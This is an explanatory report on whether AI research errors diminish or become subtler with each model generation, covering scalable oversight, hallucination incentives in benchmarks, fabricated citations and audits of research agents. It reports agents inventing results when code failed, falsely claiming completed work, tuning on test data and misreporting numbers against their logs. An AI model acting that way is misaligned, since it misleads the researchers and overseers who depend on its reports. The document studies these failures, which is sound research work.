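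People who expect slop to fade can answer that the commercial pressure is changing. A chatbot may do well by flattering its user, but an agent that runs a company's accounts has to get them right. As more of the market moves to such work, developers should reward correctness more and agreement less. Training will probably stay mixed, though, because the same models also talk to people. Customers who use models for alignment research also want correct answers, but they often can't tell whether they have received one, so their satisfaction is a poor guide for training.

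### Reviewers that improve with authors

The people who expect slop to fade don't have to assume that authors stop making subtle mistakes. Reviewers may get better at the same time:

1. A model that can write research can also review it, so each new generation of authors brings a new generation of reviewers.
2. Checking a piece of work is usually easier than producing it.
3. So reviewers should keep up with authors, and catch more of the errors that remain.

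This would answer one worry from the previous section, where an AI judge caught far fewer of a strong model's errors than of a weak model's. The judge stayed the same while the model it was judging improved, but in practice a laboratory could replace the judge as well.

Bowkis and colleagues consider several ways to help reviewers. Some would improve human review directly, by selecting and training reviewers better, or by using software that makes an agent point out its most important decisions. Bowkis and colleagues doubt these would be enough, because no interface can remove the limits of human judgement. More ambitious proposals, known as *scalable oversight*, use AI to break a difficult judgement into parts that people can manage. In *debate*, for instance, two AI agents argue about whether a piece of work is sound. If the debate works as intended, the agents narrow their disagreement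 to one crucial step, and a person has to judge only that step.

The main difficulty for these proposals is the second premise. Checking is easier than producing when a mistake is obvious once someone points it out. But if the crucial step is deciding whether an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is evidence about a much larger one, experts may disagree even after hearing the best arguments on each side. Breaking up the problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues call it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

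Putting the parts back together is also difficult. This is fairly simple in a debate about a mathematical proof, because the proof is valid if every step is. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain findings, and the uncertainties may be connected in ways that nobody has noticed, as in the example of the ten papers. Reviewers could judge every paper correctly and still reach the wrong overall conclusion. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing scalable oversight methods don't solve this problem satisfactorily.

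Demski's experience is a mild warning too. He also thought that checking proofs was easier than generating them, so he expected AI to be good at writing only valid steps. But the models he used wrote invalid steps even though they could discuss the relevant mathematics. A model that can check something may not do so unless someone asks it to.

### What each side predicts

This table lists what each position implies people should see as models improve. Most entries are inferences from the arguments, not forecasts that either side has published.

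| What to observe | If slop fades | If slop becomes subtler |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate where a reliable test exists | Falls | Falls |
| Error rate in research that is hard to check | Also falls, perhaps after a delay | Falls more slowly, or stops falling |
| Catch rate when reviewers use models as new as the author | Holds steady or rises | Falls |
| Time a specialist needs to find an error | Stays about the same | Rises with each generation |
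| Response to a problem the model can't solve | "I don't know", or partial work with the gaps marked | An answer that looks complete |
| Verdict on an idea that the user clearly likes | The same as on a stranger's idea | More favourable than on a stranger's idea |
| Time before errors in accepted work come to light | Stays about the same | Grows from hours to months or years |

Both positions predict better results on maths and coding benchmarks, so those results don't help decide between them. How models respond to unsolvable problems is more useful evidence, and fairly easy to study. If models say they can't solve such problems more often as they improve, that would count against Demski's view that training favours convincing answers.

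The results could easily be mixed, as in the invented example of the old and new models. Demski would then be right about subtlety and his critics right about the overall trend.

To test the prediction about catch rates, researchers need problems where someone already knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research questions settled after the model's training cutoff, so that the model can't have seen the answers. They also suggest tasks that are easy for an expert to judge but hard for a non-expert. The non-expert stands in for a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge the work, and the expert can count what the non-expert missed.

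## Do newer models hallucinate less?

Newer models generally give fewer false answers to factual questions, although some releases have been worse than their predecessors, and some of the best-informed models still guess when they don't know. Hallucination is easier to measure than most errors in research because testers can choose questions with known answers. The two sides of the dispute disagree about whether better models will more often say "I don't know" when they can't answer, and evidence on hallucination bears on that question.

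### Why models make up facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to two stages of a model's development. (Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.) In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which produces some falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true. In the second, developers try to train the falsehoods out, but they judge the results with tests that reward guessing.

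A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday that way. A model trained on thousands of obituaries learns that "was born on" comes before a date, and it will supply a date whether or not the right one was in its training data. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

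Their proof compares writing statements with marking them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones of the kind found in the training text, and the other half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that does badly on the quiz must also write falsehoods:

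error rate ≥ 2 × (share of quiz answers wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. This ratio is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the quiz covers only birthdays that the model has never seen, the model can do little better than guess at random. It will get about half the quiz wrong, which implies an error rate near 100%.

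The proof also gives a rule of thumb for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears so often that models seldom get it wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

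Other errors do have a pattern that a better model can learn, so more capable models should make fewer of them. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and found one. But reasoning cannot recover a birthday that was never in the training text, so a model without a search engine can only guess or abstain.

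Kalai and colleagues don't consider hallucination inevitable, because a model can always abstain. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Their lower bound applies to pretrained models, and later training can teach a model to abstain.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability *p* scores *p* points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Even a random guess at a birthday is worth about 0.003 points.

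Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence a model should have before it answers. The expected score from answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

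Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". This can make a less reliable model look better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of their work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question, and more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored higher on accuracy because it got slightly more questions right.

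They also tried a simple remedy on four newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy.

This may help explain the flawed but finished-looking proofs that puzzled Demski. If a test gives no credit for an incomplete proof, a model loses nothing by inventing the missing step. The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from it.

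### Two ways to count wrong answers

A "hallucination rate" can mean the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, or the share of wrong answers among only the questions it failed to answer correctly. AA-Omniscience, a factual test that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs without web search, uses the second definition.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Out of every 100 questions, it gave a wrong answer to about 49 of the 61 it failed to answer correctly, and mostly abstained on the rest. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, answered 57% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%, which means it gave a wrong answer to about 37 out of every 100 questions.

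So the newer model gave fewer wrong answers overall, but was more likely to guess when it didn't know. The drop in wrong answers matters to someone who cares how many false statements they receive, but the increased guessing is closer to Demski's worry about how a model behaves at the limits of its knowledge.

Mixing the two up leads to large mistakes. The blog Live in the Future divides GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate by its 57% accuracy and concludes that the model gives 1.51 wrong answers for every right one. The percentages have different denominators, and the correct figure is about 0.65.

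### The record so far

The best-known setback came in April 2025, when OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) showed its new reasoning models o3 and o4-mini hallucinating more than the earlier o1. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated on about 33% of questions and o4-mini on more, according to The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals*. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, an independent study, found something similar when four models analysed the causes of treatment incidents. In that test, o3 hallucinated in 61% of cases, against 32% for the older GPT-4o. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 11%, so not all new models had this problem.

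OpenAI's later releases did better, though GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5. The share of all responses with at least one major factual error was 7.3% for GPT-5, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI figures reported by Aigazine. These rates are for prompts modelled on ordinary ChatGPT use, so they can't be compared with the PersonQA or AA-Omniscience rates. Without web search, GPT-5.2's rate was higher, at 10.9%, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026).

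OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors for Astra than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test built from conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. OpenAI measured the share of all new responses that contained any error, and warns that the rates are much higher than in normal use. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement. If GPT-5.6 Sol had made some of the reported errors, a new model could do better on those conversations without being more reliable overall.

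The system card also reports a more direct test of whether models admit their limits. OpenAI gave models tasks that normally need web search but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave this out of its final message.

Anthropic's models also show that abstention can keep errors down. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises a multilingual factual test from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model answered 12.1% of questions incorrectly and said it was unsure on 55.2%. That implies it answered about 33% correctly and gave wrong answers to about 18% of the rest.

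The table shows the AA-Omniscience results on both measures. Some entries are calculated from the accuracy, hallucination rate and net score (right answers minus wrong ones) reported in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and the sources above. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it, and rows from different versions are not directly comparable.

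| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong, among all questions | Wrong, among questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | at most 66% | at most 18% | at most 53% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |

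(The limits for Claude Opus 5.5 follow from its net score of 48 and from its absence from the two highest places for accuracy, which Fable 5.1 holds.)

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives over four times as many wrong answers. Google's models have changed most in this respect. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave wrong answers to 50% of the questions it didn't answer correctly on the original test, while Gemini 4 Argon did so for 4% on version 1.1.

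However, a model can get a low rate on that measure without knowing much, by declining nearly every question it can't answer. In August 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list was 1%, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B.

These results partly support both sides. OpenAI's step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 fits Demski's view that a more capable model may still tend to give a confident answer rather than leave a gap. Gemini 4 shows that a leading model can have broad knowledge and still abstain. Whether a model abstains seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on its general capability.

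### Fake citations in published papers

Fake citations were spreading through the scientific literature while test scores were improving. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. It estimates that papers from 2025 in these collections contain 146,932 citations to works that don't exist.

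Zhao and colleagues searched for each cited title in two large databases and then, if necessary, on Google Scholar. Some real references also fail this search, because the source is obscure or software misread the title. The share of references that failed was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so they count only the rise above that level as hallucination. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of all references on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which specialises in social science and law. The total for the year assumes the trend up to August continued until December.

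Maxim Topaz and colleagues published a second audit, of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

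The two audits report very different rates of fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues found that roughly 0.013% of references in late 2025 were fabricated, about a twentieth of the rate Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central. The rates differ partly because Topaz and colleagues excluded references without a PubMed identifier. According to the text of the letter in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, they also found that 91% of the references they flagged were really fabricated, but did not measure how many fabrications they missed. The evidence that fabrications have increased is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how many there are.

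### Why the count can rise while models improve

The number of fake citations in print can rise even as models invent them less often, because it also depends on how many authors use models, how many references they take from them and how carefully they check. As a hypothetical example, suppose authors take 500 of every 100,000 references from a model that makes up 40% of its citations. If they check none of them, 200 fakes get into print. If a few years later they take 10,000 of every 100,000 from a model that makes up 5%, and still check none, 500 fakes get into print.

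Newer models probably fabricate a smaller share of their citations. Walters and Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023) combined six early studies and found that 51% of 732 citations from ChatGPT were fabricated. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) found that 19.9% of 176 citations were fabricated when GPT-4o wrote literature reviews on mental health. Both figures are shares of all the citations a model produced, so growing use doesn't affect them. But the studies covered different subjects and used different prompts, which alone could account for much of the difference. Within the GPT-4o study, the rate was 6% for depression and 28% to 29% for two less familiar disorders, as one would expect if models mostly hallucinate about facts that rarely appear in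 their training text.

The mix of people writing papers has also changed. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors whose arXiv papers contained hallucinated citations had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, but that this gap had largely closed by 2025. People prone to this mistake were writing a larger share of the literature, which would raise the number of hallucinated citations even if models had stayed the same.

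AI use is very likely a major cause of the rise, since fields and papers with more signs of AI writing also have more hallucinated citations. The biomedical audit couldn't determine the cause, but it lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, among the possibilities (Practical Neurology summarises these limits). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* includes another possible cause, changes in which journals the database covers. Publication delay is a further complication, because a paper published in 2026 may contain citations generated by a 2024 or 2025 model.

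A future drop in the count would be just as hard to interpret. Publishers could lower the count by running every reference list through an automatic checker, even if models kept inventing citations at the same rate.

### An easy error to check

Anyone with a search engine can usually find out in a minute whether a cited paper exists, without understanding the subject. Developers can use the same check, either by giving a model a search tool or by training it on whether its citations match real records. They can therefore remove most fake references without making the model any better at judging what the papers show.

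A model that stops inventing sources can still misreport real ones or rely on flawed ones, and these errors are harder to catch. Suppose an AI-written paper states that a drug halves the risk of stroke and cites a clinical trial. If the trial doesn't exist, a search will show that. If it exists but found no effect, someone has to read it to find the error. If it did report that effect but had a flawed design, the reader also needs to know enough about clinical trials to recognize the flaw.

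In the GPT-4o study, 33 of the fabricated citations came with a DOI, the permanent link that journals give to an article. For 21 of them, the link worked but led to an unrelated paper, so a reader who only tested the link would have accepted them. Models also cite real papers with the wrong authors, title or year, an error that *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes from fabrication.

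Zhao and colleagues call invented titles the most detectable form of citation error. They think it is more common for a real paper to be cited for a claim it doesn't make, and there is no reliable way yet to find those errors at scale. Their count of invented titles could therefore fall to zero while the other error continued.

Factual tests are similarly limited to questions with known answers, whereas new research contains claims that nobody has recorded. *Innovation* (2026) describes a 2024 definition that counts any statement as a hallucination if it falls outside the body of documents that the training text comes from. Under that definition, even a correct proof of a new theorem would be a hallucination. Looking up a new result can't establish whether it is true, and when an agent falsely reports that it ran an experiment, the evidence is in its logs, not in a reference database.

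## Do research agents make fewer errors with each model generation?

Research agents don't make fewer errors with every release. When tested on the same scientific problems, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic misreport their work much less often than the models before them, but one earlier Anthropic model did slightly worse than its predecessor. No agent has yet met all the conditions that scientists set for those problems.

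### The agents of 2025

In 2024, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, a system for taking a research project from first idea to finished paper. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested it on ways to make recommendation software use less energy, with GPT-4o as the underlying model. Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. Some flaws were obvious, such as a section that read "Conclusions Here", but others could be found only by checking the code. In one experiment, the system planned to compare four settings of a method but used the same setting throughout. It also never reran the standard method that the new one appeared to beat.

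Beel and colleagues compared the AI Scientist's seven papers to the work of a student rushing to finish an assignment. But they described the weaknesses as technical hurdles that later systems would probably overcome, an early version of the view that slop diminishes as models improve. The AI Scientist's own reviewing function recommended rejecting all seven papers, but this is weak evidence of their quality, because it overlooked their most serious flaws and rejected four of five human-written papers that human reviewers had accepted.

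The best-known figure from 2025 is that coding agents fabricate or invalidate their results about 80% of the time. It comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 201 open-ended machine learning tasks. *MLR-Bench* tested the experimental stage on only ten of these, with a single agent, Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. When its code crashed, the agent tended to make up plausible numbers and carry on, even when explicitly told not to fabricate anything.

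Human reviewers caught some of this from the paper alone. One noticed that random guessing had scored 0.65 on a test where it should score about 0.5. LLM judges with access to the code found more cases, but how they rank research agents can depend on which model does the grading. Chen and colleagues had two such judges rate the soundness of papers by the team's own agent and by a later version of the AI Scientist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the AI Scientist 5.0 out of 10 and the team's agent 2.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed the ranking, giving the AI Scientist 2.4 and the team's agent 5.6.

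### Fifteen open problems

Lee and colleagues gave all nine of their agents the same 15 problems, so the results can be compared across models. Ten scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, proposed the problems as unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The fields included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. About half the problems were exploratory, such as finding where a method fails, and had no single number to optimise.

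The scientists also set the conditions for success, which the agents were told in advance. In one problem, an agent had to devise a strategy for choosing the next measurement in an X-ray experiment. For the top result, the strategy had to match the accuracy of two existing methods with at most half the measurements, on at least four of five test functions. The agents had internet access, substantial computing power and no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the researchers relaunched it up to five times so that it could check and improve its work.

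A paper had to satisfy three conditions:

- *integrity*: the paper passes the integrity check, which requires, for example, that every number can be traced to the agent's logs
- *completeness*: the agent has delivered all the required files and records
- *sufficiency*: the results reach the standard that the scientist set

Each condition had many criteria, and a paper had to meet all of them. GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times, and a paper met a criterion only if it passed that criterion in at least three of the four gradings.

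None of the 135 papers satisfied all three conditions. Integrity failures affected 114, only one paper was complete, and none reached the scientist's standard. Completeness is a poor measure of slop, because a truthful and interesting paper fails if the agent didn't supply, say, a dated plan written before the tests. Missing or inadequate files and records affected 128 papers. Integrity is closer to what the dispute is about, although the failures range from a mismatch between paper and code to the misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined.

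### One generation to the next

The table shows how many criteria each agent met. "Task criteria" combines completeness and sufficiency, so it indicates how well the agent did its task.

| Model | Integrity criteria met | Task criteria met | Papers meeting every integrity criterion (of 15) | Papers meeting at least 90% of them (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
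| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's two models fit the view that research slop diminishes as models become more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 11.3% of the integrity criteria, and GPT-6 Astra failed 2.2%. Failures on the task criteria fell proportionally less, from 25.1% to 16.4%, which is the opposite of what we would expect if truthfulness always improved more slowly than competence.

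Anthropic's Opus models improved less steadily. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the share of task criteria met rose by almost seven percentage points, but the share of integrity criteria met fell by almost six. The number of papers with false claims of completed work also rose, from nine to 11. Opus 5 therefore did the tasks better but reported its work no more truthfully, and perhaps less so. Opus 5.5 then improved sharply on both sets of criteria, and only two of its papers contained such a claim.

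Two releases are too few to establish a trend in truthfulness. Someone who tested only the first two Opus models could have concluded that more capable agents are less truthful, and could have concluded the opposite from testing only the last two.

The other models' results also suggest that truthfulness doesn't always rise with competence. Claude Fable 5 was only four points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on the task criteria but 22 points behind on integrity. The six agents that never passed the integrity check met between 44% and 71% of the task criteria, yet their integrity scores all lay between 54% and 67%. The three that did pass scored well above that range. Integrity seems to have jumped in some developers' models rather than risen gradually with capability. The cause can't be determined from Lee and colleagues' results. It could be training that penalises false reports, or the software around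 the model, since most of the agents ran in software from the model's own developer.

### Why all-or-nothing scores exaggerate

A paper passes only if it meets every criterion, so small differences in reliability lead to large differences in pass rates. Suppose, as a simplification, that each paper has 20 integrity criteria and that an agent meets each one independently. GPT-6 Astra, which meets 97.8% of criteria on average, would then pass on about 64% of papers, Opus 5.5 (90.4%) on 13%, and Opus 4.8 (65.3%) on about one in 5,000. An agent that improved from 65% to 80% would still pass on only about 1% of papers.

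The zeros in the table may therefore hide progress, and the jump from zero to 11 makes progress look more sudden than it was. But the shares of criteria met show the same jump, so the scoring rule didn't create it.

Failures cluster in certain papers. GPT-5.6 Sol met a slightly smaller share of the criteria than Opus 5.5 but met all of them in more papers, which suggests that its failures were concentrated in fewer papers. When a pass required only 90% of the criteria, both models passed on nine papers.

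The strict score can still be more useful to someone who plans to rely on the results. GPT-6 Astra failed on four of 15 papers. If that rate held elsewhere and failures were independent, a collection of ten papers would have less than a 5% chance of being free of integrity failures.

### How much the grades can show

Fifteen papers per model is a small sample. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were equally reliable, chance would still produce a gap of five or more passes about one time in seven. The evidence that Opus 5.5 improved on earlier Claude models is stronger. Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 passed on none of their 45 papers between them, and if Opus 5.5 were no better, there would be only about a 0.3% chance of all four passes falling to it. (Both calculations treat the papers as independent.)

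The fall in integrity from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 could be noise. Lee and colleagues give no margin of error for it, and when they had GPT-6 Astra grade 52 papers four times, it gave the same rating every time on only 87.6% of the integrity criteria. Even if the fall is noise, there is no sign that integrity improved along with the task score.

GPT-6 Astra graded its own work as well as that of other models, and gave itself the highest marks. Lee and colleagues chose it as the judge because it gave 86.5% of the 52 papers the same overall grade each time, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But a consistent judge can still be biased. GPT-6 Astra might favour its own style of work, and it could miss its own mistakes because it makes similar errors when grading. This casts doubt on its lead over other companies' models. It matters less for comparisons between Opus models, because the same outside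 judge graded them all.

To check the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to review papers by Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with the scientists on all 41 points about whether a paper had achieved its goal. On scientific quality and impact, it agreed on about two-thirds of the points that the criteria covered. This agreement supports the task scores more than the integrity scores, because the scientists weren't asked to compare papers with logs. The check also didn't include papers by Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, whose errors may be the hardest to find.

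A more fundamental limit is that the integrity score counts only the failures that GPT-6 Astra noticed. A model would score better if it made fewer errors, but also if it made the same number and they were harder to notice. Because the improvement is so large and many of the earlier failures were crude, a real fall in the error rate seems the likelier explanation for most of it.

### Rejected by the original authors

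Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers on AI and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. The agent couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had already spent months on the questions. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for.

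The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. They did all the engineering without help, including searching the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both reviewers had found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then wrote papers about what didn't work.

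In the study of changing data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had made much the same criticism, saying that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish the conclusion. Throughout the project, the agents responded to such criticism mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Catching more errors in review doesn't improve research much if the author can't fix them.

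Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better. The agents began with ambitious claims and abandoned them when the evidence contradicted them. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five before the final draft.

The same model failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check on all 15 papers, but that check covered different problems. Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that made a conclusion more attractive, while Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any mismatch between its text and the recorded work. An agent can avoid that kind of misrepresentation and still produce many mismatches. The instruction to double-check may also have helped.

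Research agents seem to invent results outright much less often than they did in 2025, although the tasks studied were too different to quantify the improvement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up results when its code failed, whereas Opus 4.8 repaired the code and reported that its ideas hadn't worked. In Lee and colleagues' study, only two of the 135 papers presented hard-coded results as experimental findings.

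Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software to see whether another model would do better. GPT-5.6 Sol used realistic data, which Opus 4.8 had mostly failed to do, but it had nearly all the same other weaknesses. It used up its whole budget in just over two days, much of it on trying out ideas before it had tested any of them properly. Kirgis and colleagues also mention separate experiments in which frontier models succeeded at tasks more often but remained poor at judging whether they had succeeded.

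Two questions can't support a general conclusion, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit something and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards papers about negative results. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which could have influenced the design. The strongest models in Lee and colleagues' table, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, have not had the same test.

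Other agents have done better with human reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes ScientistTwo, a system whose papers reviewers judged comparable to accepted conference papers. But its tasks had scores that a computer could calculate, and its builders ran the evaluation themselves.

### Tests that cover more than one generation

Many other studies in 2026 tested research agents only once. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) put agents under pressure to finish tasks that contained traps, and found fabrication or misrepresentation in 34.2% of 231 runs. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three agents in 13 areas of computer science and found fabricated results, as well as papers that fell well below the standard of leading conferences. *RIDAR* (2026) counted an average of 17.6 integrity violations per complete research project, compared with 7.2 per machine-learning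 competition, where the agent mainly has to raise a score.

Each study set different tasks and defined failure in its own way, so the 80% from MLR-Bench, the 34% from SciIntegrity-Bench and the 84% of papers that failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check can't show whether agents improved or got worse over time.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* argues that only tests repeated on later models can show progress, and that an older model's score is weak evidence about a newer one. Its example is Terminal-Bench Science, a benchmark of 70 tasks from real scientific work, such as analysing data and running simulations. Newer models score higher on it. The benchmark's team measured Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra come from the models' developers. The tasks also have reference solutions and automatic tests, so the scores don't show whether agents report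 their work truthfully when nothing checks it.

Direct comparisons of model generations don't always show fewer errors in newer models. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of older and newer models on research-level mathematics, including models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen). The newer model gave more fabricated references per answer in every pair, and several times as many in three of them, mainly because the newer models cited far more sources. The share of references that were fabricated didn't rise in every pair.

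The suggested explanation is that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find. The models had no internet access in this test, so they may have kept citing and invented the sources. An agent that can search might do much better. But the same mechanism could operate in research papers. A more capable agent runs more experiments and reports more numbers, so even if each number is as reliable as before, the paper is more likely to contain a false one.

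## What kinds of errors remain in the work of the strongest agents?

The strongest agents still describe experiments that differ slightly from the ones they ran, and some report only their luckiest results. Readers can rarely detect these errors from the paper alone. But in the one study that sorts errors by type, stronger agents made no type of error more often than weaker agents did. Their remaining errors are subtler on average mainly because they no longer make most of the crude ones.

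### Failures by type

Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures in their agents' papers into seven types, and one paper could have several. The table compares three Anthropic models that never passed the integrity check with the three models that sometimes did.

| Papers with this failure, out of 45 | Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 | Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code don't match | 42 | 10 |
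| Numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 39 | 8 |
| False claims of completed work | 29 | 7 |
| Test data used during development | 10 | 5 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 9 | 0 |
| Misreported results for the existing method | 3 | 0 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 0 | 0 |

False claims of completed work appeared in 9 to 11 of the 15 papers by each of the three weaker agents. They appeared in four papers by GPT-5.6 Sol, two by Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-6 Astra.

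Tuning a method on the test data fell least. Researchers set these data aside for a final test, so an agent that adjusts its method to suit them will get a score that is too high, and the paper can mislead even if it reports that score accurately. This failure fell by half, while the three more common ones fell by about three-quarters, so its share of all recorded failures rose from 8% to 17%. Only 15 papers were affected, so the slower fall could be due to chance.

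The table has only two entries for GPT-6 Astra's four failing papers, so at least two of those papers failed for reasons that none of the seven types covers. Categories that describe common failures may be a poor fit for the errors that the strongest agents still make.

Many of the mismatches between the agents' claims and their logs are small. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give typical examples from the judge's notes, such as a claim of 400 passes through the training data when the logs show 320, or a claim of ten repeats when the agent ran nine. Nothing in the agent's paper would make a reader doubt either figure.

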